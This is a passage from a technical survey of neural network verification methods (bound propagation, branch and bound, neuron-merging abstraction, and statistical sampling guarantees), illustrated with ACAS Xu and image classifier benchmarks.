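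Back-substitution also helps compare outputs, which most of the ACAS Xu properties require. Singh and colleagues give an example in which one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and another between 0 and 2. The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that the first output is always larger. If the verifier treats the first output minus the second as an additional neuron and substitutes back to the inputs, it finds that this difference lies between 1 and 4, which proves that the first output is always larger.

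For a network with L layers of up to n neurons each, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²L steps, and the verifier can process all neurons in a layer in parallel. Zhang and colleagues used their method, CROWN, to compute bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. CROWN proved robustness to input changes up to 26% larger than those covered by Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required each neuron's upper and lower bounding lines to be parallel. CROWN also works with curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, which an exact solver for piecewise-linear functions cannot handle directly.

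### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

Choosing better lines tightens the bounds only up to a limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a broad class of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, cannot give a better bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every undecided ReLU. These methods enclose each activation function separately in a convex region, and the triangle is the smallest such region for an undecided ReLU. In the example, the linear program's bound is 0.75, so no choice of slopes can prove y ≤ 0.6.

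To test how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron in a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They then bounded the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that an attacker can cause it to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most ε. The table covers an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. Some of the exact solver's results are ranges because it had a limit of one hour per image and sometimes ran out of time.

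| Training | ε | Exact solver | Triangles, upper bound | Fast linear bounds, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16 to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.18 to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The best possible triangle relaxations removed less than half of the gap between the fast bounds and the exact solver's upper limit. The gap was small only for the network trained using linear bounds. Engineers who can retrain a network with such bounds therefore have a way to avoid a large gap, but this option isn't available to someone who must verify a finished network.

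One response is to describe each individual neuron more exactly. The triangle relates a ReLU's output to its weighted sum b, not to the separate inputs in that sum. Suppose a neuron computes f = max(0, x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 1. The inequality f ≤ x2 + 1 holds for all inputs in this range and lowers the upper bound at that point to 0. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) adds inequalities of this kind and obtains better bounds than any method restricted to triangles. These inequalities do not help with y ≤ 0.6, because each ReLU in that example has only one input.

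Multi-neuron constraints limit several outputs together. In the example, f1 − f2 ≤ 0.5 holds for every x, although neither triangle implies it, and adding it proves the claim. Useful constraints are hard to find among thousands of neurons because working out the exact joint shape of a large group takes a lot of computation. Tools such as kPoly and PRIMA therefore work with small groups.

### Branching on graphics processors

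The other response is to split the problem into cases again, but to stop working on a case as soon as its bound is good enough. This is branch and bound. In the example, the verifier can split on the first ReLU:

- If x is negative, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0.
- If x is at least 0, then f1 = x, and b2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With λ = 1 for the second ReLU, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both cases satisfy the claim, and the bound of 0.5 is the true maximum. The verifier did not have to split on the second ReLU. On a large network, leaving ReLUs undecided in this way accounts for most of the computation saved over an exact search. If necessary, the verifier can continue until it has decided every ReLU, so the method is complete.

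α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, bounds each case by back-substitution. The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, called λ above. The tool treats them as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each number a small step in the direction that tightens the bound. In the example this moves the slope from 0 towards 0.5 and the bound from 1 towards 0.75. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

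The β stands for multipliers that bring the split into the bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced them because ordinary back-substitution ignores most of what a split implies. Suppose the verifier splits the example on the second ReLU instead of the first. In the branch where that ReLU is inactive, f2 = 0 and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The maximum over the original input range is 1, at x = 1, even though x cannot exceed 0.5 in this branch. Since 0.5 − x is never negative there, the verifier may add β(0.5 − x) to the bound for any β ≥ 0:

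y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 + β(0.5 − x) = (0.5 − β)x + 0.5 + 0.5β.

With β = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.75. The same technique lowers the other branch's bound from 1.5 to 0.75. Contradictory splits, such as x < 0 together with x ≥ 0.5, leave a branch with no inputs. The verifier can detect this because the bound then falls without limit as the multipliers grow.

Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and with l and u fixed for every neuron, the bound equals the optimum of the linear program with the same splits. If the tool also improves l and u, its bound can be tighter than that optimum. The arithmetic is mainly matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many branches at once. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with BaBSR, an older verifier based on linear programs, on 100 robustness properties of an image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property.

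| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, same rule for choosing splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better rule for choosing splits | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. β-CROWN used the same splitting rule and examined about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time. BaBSR's developers reported its figures from different hardware, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

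Wang and colleagues also compared branching with the tighter relaxations. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images for which each method proved robustness. The last column gives an upper limit, the percentage of images for which a search found no successful attack. OptC2V is the more exact of the two algorithms in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

| Network | Linear bounds alone | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
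|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | – | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | – | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. Branching did at least as well as the tighter relaxations on every network and was usually faster. The result in the first row is partly due to another technique, because in that case the tool spent 80% of its time computing l and u with an exact optimiser before it began to branch.

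Verifiers can also combine the two responses. Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are inequalities, such as f1 − f2 ≤ 0.5, that hold for every real behaviour of the network but exclude part of the relaxation. Some come from a general-purpose optimiser. Another component, BICCOS, derives them from branches that the verifier has already settled, much as conflict analysis reuses contradictions in an exact solver.

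### What Clip-and-Verify adds

Even with good multipliers, splitting on the second ReLU left a bound of 0.75 in both branches. The remaining error comes from the first ReLU, whose upper line still uses the original bounds l = −1 and u = 1. Recomputing l and u for every neuron in every branch would be slow, so α,β-CROWN normally kept the values computed at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to update them with little computation, which is now part of the tool.

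In the branch where x is below 0.5, their method first shrinks the input range to [−1, 0.5]. The upper bound on the first ReLU's input then drops from 1 to 0.5, and that ReLU's upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, so y is at most 0.5. In the other branch, the range shrinks to [0.5, 1], where both ReLUs are active and y is exactly 0.5. A single split on either ReLU now proves the claim.

A bound that fails to prove the claim for the whole range can still prove it for part of the range. With λ = 0, the linear bound on the whole range is y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which proves the claim only for x up to 0.2. Earlier verifiers discarded this partial result and split the range. Clip-and-Verify removes the proved part and continues with [0.2, 1], where the first ReLU is active and the second has bounds of −0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the new bound is 0.5, which completes the proof without splitting a ReLU. In practice,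 the tool splits the input box first and then clips both halves, because this often removes more.

With several inputs, a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 usually cuts the box at an angle. Relaxed clipping keeps the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. If the coefficient a_i is positive, input x_i can be at most

(−c − the smallest possible sum of the other terms a_j x_j) / a_i,

and a negative coefficient gives a lower limit in the same way. The tool then inserts the smaller box into the linear bounds it has already stored for each neuron. For one network, Zhou and colleagues put this at 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

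Complete clipping also excludes the corners of the box that violate the constraints. For selected neurons, it minimises or maximises the stored linear bound over the remaining part of the box. With one constraint, this reduces to choosing a single multiplier, which the tool finds exactly by sorting one candidate value per input. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi at similar accuracy.

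Zhou and colleagues measured the savings on three competition benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input box. The benchmarks are ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability of systems controlled by neural networks) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems such as databases). The relaxed figures below include splitting before clipping.

| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
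| ACAS Xu | Subproblems | 7,154,387 | 2,557,715 | 1,533,068 |
| ACAS Xu | Time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| lsnc | Subproblems | 142,293,985 | 66,412,652 | 5,334,421 |
| lsnc | Time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| nn4sys | Subproblems | 4,440,252 | 2,300,894 | 2,141,288 |
| nn4sys | Time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 79% of the subproblems on ACAS Xu and 96% on lsnc, but the time fell much less. On nn4sys it nearly doubled the time, because the extra work on each subproblem took more time than it saved. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. For ACAS Xu, the 150 seconds cover the proofs of 139 properties. Reluplex took hours per network on average for φ1 alone, though on older hardware.

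The savings matter most when the verifier would otherwise not finish. On a task that required proving a simulated quadrotor stable, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished in 22, after more than a billion subproblems. With a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

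Clipping also helps when the verifier splits on ReLUs and uses cutting planes. On oval22, a set of difficult image robustness problems, at most 29 properties can be true. β-CROWN proved 20 of them, BICCOS proved 25, and BICCOS with clipping proved 27. On a larger benchmark, cifar100, they proved 119, 121 and 131 respectively, out of at most 168. BICCOS with clipping found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the other 37 before time ran out.

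## Can a smaller network stand in for a large one?

The methods in the previous section keep every neuron and simplify the values it can take. A verifier can also merge neurons to get a smaller network to check. If the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every allowed input, any upper limit proved for the smaller network also holds for the original.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, showed how to build such a network from ReLUs. They assume a single output y and a property of the form y ≤ c. Properties that compare several outputs can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. For example, ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is above zero exactly when y2 exceeds at least one of y1 and y3.

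### Sorting and merging neurons

Merging two neurons introduces an error, and that error must only be able to increase the network's output. Elboher and colleagues therefore sort the hidden neurons into four classes, by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether increasing the neuron's value raises or lowers the network's output. Most neurons initially fit no class because they have outgoing weights of both signs. The verifier replaces each of these with up to four copies, which have the same incoming weights and so compute the same value. Each copy keeps only the outgoing weights that belong to its class. The network's output stays the same, but the number of hidden neurons can grow fourfold, from 300 to 1,200 for an ACAS Xu network.

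The sorting starts at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time.

| Outgoing weights | Raising the next layer's neurons | Raising this neuron | Incoming weight after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the output | Raises the output | The larger |
| Positive | Lowers the output | Lowers the output | The smaller |
| Negative | Raises the output | Lowers the output | The smaller |
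| Negative | Lowers the output | Raises the output | The larger |

Two neurons may merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes either the larger or the smaller of the two weights, and the last column shows which. The same rule sets its bias. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights.

Suppose that two values h1 and h2, each between 0 and 1, feed two neurons and an output:

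n1 = ReLU(2h1 + h2), n2 = ReLU(h1 + 3h2), y = n1 + 2·n2.

Both neurons have positive outgoing weights and both raise the output, so they belong to the same class. The merged neuron takes the larger weight from h1, which is 2, and the larger weight from h2, which is 3. Its outgoing weight is 1 + 2 = 3. The smaller network is

m = ReLU(2h1 + 3h2), y′ = 3m.

Because h1 and h2 are never negative, m is at least as large as both n1 and n2, and so y′ is at least as large as y. The argument would fail for negative values, because if h1 were −1, a larger weight would give a smaller sum. ReLU outputs are never negative, but some of a network's inputs can be, such as the angle θ in ACAS Xu. A verifier can shift each input so that its range starts at zero and correct the biases to match.

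The example from the previous section, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), cannot shrink in this way because one of its ReLUs raises the output and the other lowers it, which puts them in different classes.

### Verifying, replaying and splitting

The original network's output has a maximum of 11, at h1 = h2 = 1, where n1 = 3 and n2 = 4. The smaller network's maximum is 15, at the same point. If the property is y ≤ 16, a solver can prove it on the smaller network, and the original does not need a separate check.

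If the property is y ≤ 12, the solver finds a counterexample on the smaller network, for instance h1 = h2 = 1. The verifier replays this input on the original network, which outputs 11, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then splits m back into n1 and n2 and reruns the solver, which now proves the property. In this case, the abstraction added one solver run. If the property is y ≤ 10, the same input is a real counterexample, and the verifier can report it without splitting m.

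This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, and comes from the verification of conventional hardware and software. It is sound because every network in the sequence outputs at least as much as the original. It also terminates if each solver run does, because there are only finitely many merged neurons to split. In the worst case, however, the last run is on a network with every neuron restored, including the extra copies from the sorting step.

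When a merged neuron stands for many originals, the verifier has to choose which one to separate first. Elboher and colleagues replay the spurious counterexample on both networks, multiply each neuron's change in value by the change in each of its incoming weights, and pick the neuron with the largest product. In the example, n1 has the value 3 and m has the value 5, and the weight from h2 has risen from 1 to 3, so n1 scores 2 × 2 = 4, while n2 scores only 1. In a larger group, the verifier would separate n1 first.

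The method must also decide how far to merge neurons at the start. One strategy stops merging as soon as the smaller network violates the property on any of a set of sample inputs. Another, called abstraction to saturation, merges everything it can, which leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or at most 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network. Elboher and colleagues expected the first strategy to do better, but saturation was almost always faster on ACAS Xu, apparently because the solver handles very small networks so quickly that extra rounds take little time.

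### The first results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues ran Marabou, an exact solver that succeeded Reluplex, with and without merging. They checked two properties on each of the 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou solved 58 of the 90 queries with merging and 35 without. On the queries both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

The networks that produced these answers were larger on average than the originals, with 385 nodes compared with 310 in an ACAS Xu network, counting inputs and outputs. They were still easier to verify, so size seems to be a poor guide to how long a solver will take. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were easier because many of the original neurons remained merged.

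On 900 robustness queries, merging reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, with an average of 104 nodes, but it solved only 805 queries, while Marabou alone solved 893. The queries also favoured coarse networks, because Elboher and colleagues had chosen input points where the best advisory was far ahead of the second best. When the margin is wide, even a loose over-approximation can prove that their order stays the same.

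The same tool, which other papers call CEGAR-NN, did worse in later experiments. In one, it solved 233 to 327 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, depending on the strategy, although the inputs could change by only 0.04 instead of 0.1. In another, it finished 397. These experiments had limits of one and two hours per query instead of 20, but the shorter limits cannot fully explain the drop if the queries were the same, because half of the 805 queries solved originally took no more than 0.026 seconds each.

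### Freezing neurons

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these later experiments. Its tool, NARv, changes the method in two ways. It sorts neurons only by their effect on the output, so it needs at most two copies of each neuron instead of four. Neurons don't also have to be sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights, because a neuron with positive weights to neurons that raise the output and negative weights to neurons that lower it raises the output through every connection.

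NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value over the input region if raising the neuron raises the output, and a lower bound otherwise. The tool then adds the constant's contribution to the biases of the next layer and deletes the neuron. In the example, n1 is at most 3, so freezing it gives y″ = 3 + 2·n2. The maximum of y″ is 3 + 8 = 11, which proves y ≤ 12 using a network with one hidden neuron and no refinement. Freezing loses no precision here because n1 and n2 reach their maxima at the same input. If they peaked at different inputs, the bound would be too high.

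Merges in neighbouring layers use each other's weights, so reversing them in the wrong order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv records which steps depend on which, and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

Liu and colleagues tested NARv on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 25 robustness queries for each size of allowed change. In the averages below, an unsolved query counts as ten hours, the time limit.

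| Allowed change per pixel | Marabou, average time | Marabou, solved | NARv with Marabou, average time | NARv with Marabou, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 s | 25 | 100 s | 25 |
| 0.03 | 7,085 s | 22 | 972 s | 25 |
| 0.04 | 17,063 s | 15 | 2,458 s | 25 |
| 0.05 | 28,465 s | 7 | 8,057 s | 20 |

The largest saving, 86.3%, came at a change of 0.03. On the easiest queries, merging and freezing took more time than they saved. With Planet, another exact solver, the largest saving was 78%. On a classifier of small colour photographs, Marabou solved 14 of the 24 hardest queries with NARv and none without it.

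Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both strategies of CEGAR-NN on the ACAS Xu networks. For an allowed change of 0.01, NARv took 50 seconds on average, while CEGAR-NN took 629 or 1,373 seconds, depending on the strategy. Liu and colleagues describe NARv as 11.6 to 26.6 times faster, a figure they get by dividing the time saved by NARv's own time. NARv's final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original networks. CEGAR-NN's averaged 684 to 887, more than twice the original number, because its fourfold copying added more neurons than merging removed.

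### Raising the limit

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) presents CEGARETTE, a tool that keeps the merging rules of CEGAR-NN but changes the property as well as the network. If merging is certain to raise the output by at least d, the verifier can raise the output limit for the smaller network from c to c + d. To find d, it computes an upper bound u on the original network's output and a lower bound l on the smaller network's output. If l is greater than u, merging always raises the output by at least d = l − u.

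In the paper's example, the input x lies between 20 and 21, the hidden neurons compute 10x and x, and the output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. The property requires the output to be at most 800. The original network outputs at most 714, but the merged network outputs 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470 and exceeds the limit for every input. The merged network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's, so its limit can be raised to 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network stays within that limit, so the original network satisfies the property.

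However, raising the limit cannot prove a property that the bounds do not already prove. The solver must show that the smaller network's output never exceeds c + l − u. That output is never below l, so the proof can succeed only if c + l − u is at least l, which means u ≤ c. But u is an upper bound on the original network's output, so u ≤ c proves the property without merging or solving anything. In the example, u is 714 and c is 800, so the bound is enough to prove the property. Raising the limit can still help when a property is false, because it excludes some spurious counterexamples and may lead the solver to a real one sooner.

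CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries in total, 65% more than CEGAR-NN's 1,618. On the ACAS Xu queries, Cohen and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bounds u and l. With simple intervals, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. It finished 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with another method that carries linear expressions through the network. Better bounds appear to account for most of the improvement, and running the bounds alone on the same queries would show how much merging contributed.

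### Grouping neurons by behaviour

The methods described so far choose neurons largely by their weights, but two neurons with different weights may behave alike on the inputs that matter. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on sample inputs, records each neuron's values and groups neurons whose values are close. It keeps one neuron from each group, with its incoming weights unchanged, and transfers the others' outgoing weights to it.

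The resulting network can be much smaller. A digit classifier with six layers of 1,000 neurons lost 61.7% of its neurons while its accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. But the smaller network's output can be lower than the original's. If n2 represents both neurons in the worked example, the output becomes 3·n2, which is 3 at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, while the original outputs 4. A proof that 3·n2 stays below some limit therefore doesn't bound y until the verifier adds a bound on the error.

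Ashok and colleagues derive such a bound from the distance between each neuron and its representative, and use it to transfer DeepPoly's results to the original network. But they measure the distance on the sample inputs, and it may be larger elsewhere. For example, n1 and n2 are both 2.5 at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, but they are 3 and 4 at h1 = h2 = 1. The proof holds over a whole region only if the error bound does too. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) draws the same distinction between merging by weights, which can give guarantees for any input, and merging by sampled behaviour, which relies on later inputs resembling the samples.

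Even when distances are measured on samples, the error bound limits how far the network can shrink. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After Ashok and colleagues removed 14.7% of the neurons, they could transfer proofs to the original network for 195 images, in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, they could transfer proofs for 63 images, and with 19.4% removed, for none, although DeepPoly still proved robustness on the smaller network for 196. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) likewise reports that 80 to 90% of neurons remain when this kind of grouping must come with formal error bounds.

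One way around the problem is to replace the original network with the smaller one, so that the proof applies to the network in use. Ashok and colleagues suggest this as a second application. They did not try their method on ACAS Xu, partly because the training data are hard to obtain and partly because they expected such compact networks to contain little redundancy.

### Does refinement use up the gain?

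Each spurious counterexample uses up a complete run of the solver on a network that turned out to be too coarse. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, in extreme cases, repeated refinement takes longer than verifying the original network directly. A comparison by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* shows that how often this happens depends on the solver.

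Their tool, ARVerifier, is designed to avoid bad merges from the start. It scores each pair of neurons by how much their value ranges overlap, how similar their values are on sample inputs and how similar their weights are. It favors merges in later layers, where errors pass through fewer layers. The sample inputs come from an attack on the original network, so they lie close to points where the property might fail. Merging stops when one of these inputs violates the property on the merged network.

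The table gives average times in seconds for three solvers, alone and with ARVerifier. The digit classifiers have 256 neurons per layer, and each pixel may change by 0.05.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN alone | With merging | VeriNet alone | With merging | Marabou alone | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 147 | 126 |
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 720 | 523 |
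| Digits, 4 layers | 497 | 421 | 1,024 | 896 | 1,435 | 1,310 |
| Digits, 6 layers | 941 | 838 | 1,094 | 845 | 1,594 | 1,454 |

Merging helped Marabou, the slowest of the three solvers, on every benchmark in the table. It slowed α,β-CROWN and VeriNet on ACAS Xu and the smallest classifier, but helped them on the larger classifiers. Across all benchmarks, it reduced total time by 11.6% for α,β-CROWN, 18.7% for VeriNet and 12.2% for Marabou. With merging, α,β-CROWN settled 323 of 336 properties within the 30-minute limit, compared with 316 without.

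Liu, Dong and colleagues also ran the older tools with VeriNet as the solver. VeriNet alone took 63,279 seconds across all benchmarks. With CEGAR-NN it took 96,826 seconds, with NARv 65,152 and with ARVerifier 51,445. (The paper reports a 26.6% gain over NARv, which is how much longer NARv took than ARVerifier; ARVerifier took 21% less time than NARv.) The objection therefore holds for the two older tools when the solver is fast. NARv's large savings came with Marabou and Planet, which were so slow on the original networks that even several rounds on coarser ones took less time.

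ARVerifier's advantage did not come from much smaller networks either. The six-layer classifier has 1,536 hidden neurons, and the network still had nearly 1,500 after the initial merging.

### Why the leading tools bound values instead

The worked example suggests one reason why α,β-CROWN bounds values in the original network instead of merging its neurons. Simple interval arithmetic gives n1 ≤ 3 and n2 ≤ 4, and so y ≤ 3 + 8 = 11, which proves y ≤ 12 in a single pass. Proving y ≤ 12 with the merged network took two solver runs. The rules for merging by weight give a looser result because they have to work for every non-negative input, and so do not use the fact that h1 and h2 are at most 1.

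Copying neurons adds a second source of error. Suppose a neuron raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, so the two effects partly cancel. Sorting gives each effect its own copy of the neuron. Merging can then make one copy's value too high and the other's too low at the same time, so the effects no longer cancel. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness, which zonotopes and back-substitution were designed to reduce.

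When a proof fails, branch and bound splits a ReLU, keeps the cases it has already proved and works only on the rest. The basic CEGAR loop splits a merged neuron instead, which changes the network for every input, so it has to start a new proof over the whole region. β-CROWN also bounds each branch so quickly that making its matrices a few per cent smaller is unlikely to save much time.

More recent methods combine merging with bounds on neuron values. Ladner and Althoff first bound every neuron's value over the input region, then substitute a constant for neurons whose ranges are narrow and close together, and add the possible error to the next layer's biases as an interval. This works for any activation function applied to neurons individually, including the sigmoid, and suits images, in which neighbouring pixels often produce similar values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged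 networks to look for sets of input features that provably determine a network's answer, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses them to produce proofs that another program can check.

Value bounds can even make a network smaller without any error. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, look for ReLUs that stay in one state throughout the input region. They delete those that are always inactive. Those that are always active merely pass on a weighted sum, so a layer needs at most as many of them as there are neurons in the next layer. In the worked example both ReLUs are always active, and the whole network reduces to

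y = (2h1 + h2) + 2(h1 + 3h2) = 4h1 + 7h2.

The reduction is exact, so it cannot introduce spurious counterexamples and needs no refinement. On the paper's benchmarks, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times faster. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in size might suggest, probably because α,β-CROWN never has to split on a ReLU whose state it has already determined. The method can remove much less when the input region is wide.

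## What do random samples prove about a network?

Sampling requires only the ability to run the network, whereas the methods described so far all read its weights. A tester draws inputs at random from the region, runs the network on each and checks the output against the property. If there are no violations, the tester can make a statistical claim, whose strength depends on the number of samples and how the tester drew them.

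### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the violation probability, the chance that an input drawn from the chosen distribution breaks the property. If p is at least ε, one sample passes with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent samples all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The tester wants this to be no larger than some small number δ:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

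If that many samples show no violation, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ε. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.99573 / 0.000100005 ≈ 29,955.8, so 29,956 samples are enough.

| Violation probability below | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

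If about 3/ε random samples produce no failures, the failure probability is below ε with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, but making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The number of samples does not depend on the network's size or architecture, although a larger network takes longer to run. For an ACAS Xu network, the 29,956 runs needed for ε = 0.0001 take about 400 million multiplications, which a modern processor finishes in about a second, while Reluplex took 50 hours to prove property φ6.

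The 95% describes the test procedure rather than the network being tested, and means that a network with a violation probability of ε or more would pass at most 5% of the time. A tester who wants 95% confidence in claims about all 186 ACAS Xu properties of the 2025 competition at once can use δ = 0.05/186 for each, which raises the number of samples per property to 82,211.

### What the bound leaves open

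The violation probability p depends on the distribution the tester chooses. The region of φ3, in which two fast aircraft meet nearly head-on, fills about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the full input range of an ACAS Xu network. If the tester sampled evenly from that range, a network that broke φ3 at every point of this region would still pass all 29,956 samples more than 99.9% of the time, and the claim "p is below 10⁻⁴" would be true. Samples drawn from φ3's region would expose the fault immediately, but the tester must already know that this region needs its own test.

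Random samples can miss wider faults when a network has more inputs, because the number of samples does not grow with the number of inputs. A box-shaped fault that spans half the range of every input fills 1/32 of a region with five inputs, but less than a billionth of a region with 30.

The bound also holds only if the samples are independent and the network was fixed before the tester drew them. Successive states of one simulated flight resemble each other, so 30,000 of them provide less evidence than 30,000 independent draws. A developer who retrains a network until it passes a set of samples needs a new set to test it.

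Finally, the bound does not show where the remaining violations are. They may be scattered over the region or all lie in one kind of encounter. In the second case, an aircraft would get the wrong advisory every time it entered such an encounter.

### Conformal prediction

The zero-failure bound applies to a rule that each output either satisfies or breaks. Conformal prediction instead produces a range that should contain the output. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Suppose an engineer has a rough formula for the score that a network gives to "clear of conflict", wants to know how far the actual score departs from the formula, and accepts an error rate of 1%.

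1. Draw 999 inputs from the chosen distribution, run the network on them and record the distance between each score and the formula's prediction. These distances are the calibration errors.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. With m errors and an error rate of ε, compute the rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
4. Read off the 990th error. If it is 12, the range for any new input runs from 12 below the formula's prediction to 12 above it.

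The range contains the network's score with a probability of at least 99%. This is because adding the error on the new input to the list gives 1,000 errors, and the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. If it falls in the first 990 places, it is no larger than the 990th calibration error. The argument assumes nothing about the network, the formula or the shape of the error distribution, so the guarantee holds even when a poor formula makes the range wide.

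The guarantee assumes that the 1,000 errors are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. It fails if the engineer calibrates on slow intruders and the aircraft then meets fast ones, or if an attacker picks the new input. The sizes of the nine largest calibration errors don't affect the range, which stays at plus or minus 12 whether they are 13 or 5,000.

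The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, and any one set may be unlucky. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a guarantee with two levels, coverage and confidence. If the range uses the error of rank ℓ, the confidence that it covers at least a share 1 − ε of inputs is 1 − F(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. For 999 calibration errors this gives:

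| Rank of the error used | Confidence that the range covers at least 99% of inputs |
|---|---|
| 990 | 54% |
| 995 | 97% |
| 999 | 99.996% |

With the largest error, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is the zero-failure bound again.

Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to networks that label every pixel of an image. One of them, BiSeNet, has 12.5 million parameters and labels street scenes of 691,200 pixels. Even a 0.1% risk per pixel would add up to far more than 100% over such an image, so they constructed one set for all outputs together instead of a separate guarantee for each pixel. Using the second-largest error among 8,000 calibration samples, they obtained a coverage of 99.9% with a confidence of 99.7%, in 18 minutes on average. For HRNetV2, which has 66 million parameters, they used 921 samples and accepted a lower coverage of 99%, which took 3.5 minutes. They call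 the altered images adversarial examples, but they drew the alterations from a fixed distribution, which a real attacker has no reason to follow.

### Estimating rare violations

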